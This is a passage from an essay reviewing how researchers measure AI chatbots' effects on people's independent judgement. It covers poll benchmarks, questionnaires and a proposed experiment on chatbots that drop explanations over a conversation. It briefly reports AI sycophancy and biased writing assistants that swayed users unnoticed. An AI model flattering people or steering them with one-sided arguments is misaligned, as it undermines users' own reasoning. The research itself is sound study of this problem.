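The polls and the AI conversations had different effects, however, on how far people disagreed. The spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 points in the polls but grew by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, although this growth was not reliably larger than in the control group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason but did not test this.

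A match in direction doesn't show that people reasoned well. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay about the benchmark, the same researchers concede that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty or one-sided arguments. Suppose a panel of shopkeepers deliberated about the owner's sales and blamed the price rise. A chatbot that gave her only that explanation would move her in the same direction and look good by this standard. The benchmark compares group averages, so it can't detect whether she stopped considering the other four explanations.

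A mismatch isn't always bad either, since a model might reflect better or newer information than the poll. The polls depend on experts to choose the briefing material. They also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. The researchers note that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and sensibly treat a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate.

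*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) grades models' replies rather than their effects on users. One of its tests checks whether replies give the context, trade-offs and resources someone needs to evaluate a question independently. On average, models met 47.1% of the criteria for good replies. A test like this could flag a reply that blames only the shop owner's prices before any owner reads it. But an incomplete reply may not harm someone who already knows the other explanations, so we can't tell from the score whether anyone's judgement got worse.

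### Asking people about their own judgement

A questionnaire is cheaper than any of these experiments. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire, tested in six studies with 1,341 people. Its items cover checking AI output, wanting to understand how the models work, and reflecting on the consequences of relying on them. People with higher scores checked claims more often and in more ways, and did better on a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered chatbot. But the scale measures a general tendency, so it is better suited to comparing people than to detecting how a conversation affected someone.

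People often fail to notice such changes, and the owner who no longer thinks of the car park can't report that she has stopped considering it. The Swedish participants who argued for altered survey answers defended views they had never expressed, and most users of the biased writing assistants denied that the assistants had influenced them.

In the four-week study, Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants as having grown more confident in the AI, and contrasted their belief that they had learned something with the decline in performance. But that decline is an average for the whole sample, so it does not show that these 18 got worse. The classification also seems rather loose, because the paper uses the same remarks from one participant, who described being "fairly passive", to illustrate both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it.

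Researchers can compare what people believe about their performance with how they actually did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this formula:

self-assessment = estimated number correct − actual number correct

If the owner thinks she judged eight claims out of ten correctly but got only five right, her score is +3. She may have been just as overconfident before she used a chatbot, so this score also needs an earlier measurement for comparison.

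The type of question also matters. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, reports that students' surrender of judgement to AI showed up in written answers and focus groups but not in closed survey items. Open questions may therefore reveal a loss of judgement that closed questions miss, but only if people have noticed it themselves.

Alam built PAUSE as a free online self-check for people who want to think about their own use of AI. It combines questions about the past two weeks with short tasks, such as finding the main flaw in a research claim. Alam states that there is no evidence that it is reliable or valid, and that he chose the boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and "strong" readings to make them easy to read. It may prompt useful reflection, but a reading of 60 out of 100 does not show that someone has lost any independent judgement.

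### What before-and-after ratings leave out

Studies of AI persuasion usually measure whether people's attitudes changed. Wardle and colleagues object that this leaves out how people evaluated what they read. They want researchers to study whether people verify an AI's claims, defer to them or examine them critically. Their suggested methods include recording whether people look things up, tracking their eye movements, asking them to think aloud and interviewing them afterwards.

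Wardle and her co-authors also argue that randomised experiments cannot control the treatment, because an LLM has a different conversation with each person. This is true, but random assignment still gives the average effect of talking to a particular chatbot. Researchers can also vary one element at a time, as Costello and colleagues did when they removed the facts. Wardle and her co-authors accept that experiments remain valuable for detecting effects, and want to use other methods alongside them.

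The added methods also have drawbacks. Someone who has to say her thoughts aloud may examine a claim more carefully than she would at home. Researchers could check for this by having only half of the participants think aloud.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is an original proposal, not a published study. It expands the comparison of three chatbots on the owner's problem into a full experiment that includes checks on how people reasoned and a test a week later.

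Participants would keep the sheet of facts about all five explanations during the conversation. The researchers would tell them that the chatbot has only the information on the sheet, so the fact that it doesn't mention the car park is not a clue. Participants would rate each explanation and then have six exchanges with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The first chatbot would mention all five explanations throughout. The second would drop the household budgets after the first exchange, the missing stock after the second and the road works after the third. The third would drop all three after the second exchange.

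The two chatbots that remove options each mention the three dropped explanations six times in total (2 + 2 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3), so they differ only in timing. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, so all three chatbots would make the same points about the price rise and the rival equally often. They would fill any remaining space with neutral remarks, for example about the shop's opening hours, and would add no evidence.

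Half of each group would then list the explanations they still considered possible, say why they had dropped any, and rate all five plus "something else". The other half would skip these questions because answering them could bring the missing explanations back to mind.

| Result straight after the conversation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both groups with removed options list fewer explanations than the group with all options, have no evidence against the missing ones and rate the price rise higher | Narrowing |
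| The same, but the effects are larger when removal is gradual | Gradual removal narrows further |
| Only the group with gradual removal narrows | People notice a sudden removal and allow for it |
| Ratings of the price rise differ, but the lists do not | A change of belief without a shorter list |
| Neither lists nor ratings differ by more than a small margin set in advance | No meaningful narrowing |

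A week later, everyone would work on the problem without the chatbot or the fact sheet. They would again list possible explanations, then choose which of the shop's records to look at first. The researchers would then show them the weekly takings, which began to fall in April, when the car park closed, and ask for new ratings. Finally, an adviser would argue that the price rise caused the fall, and the researchers would count how many of those who had settled on the road works kept their answer.

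If people in the groups with removed options chose less useful records, responded less to the April figures or gave up a right answer more often, the conversation would have reduced their independent judgement on this problem. Testing people on a second shop with a different problem would show whether the loss extended to other problems. If all three groups did equally well after a week, any narrowing straight after the conversation was probably temporary.

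The study would have to be large to detect an effect of gradual removal. Suppose ratings of the price rise have a standard deviation of 25 points. If removing the explanations raised the average from 30% to 55%, about 16 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point difference between gradual and sudden removal would take about 390 per group, or about 2,340 people in total, because half of them skip the first questions. With only 50 ratings per group, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is as large as the gap between the owner's original 30% and the 40% at which she would break even by cutting her prices.
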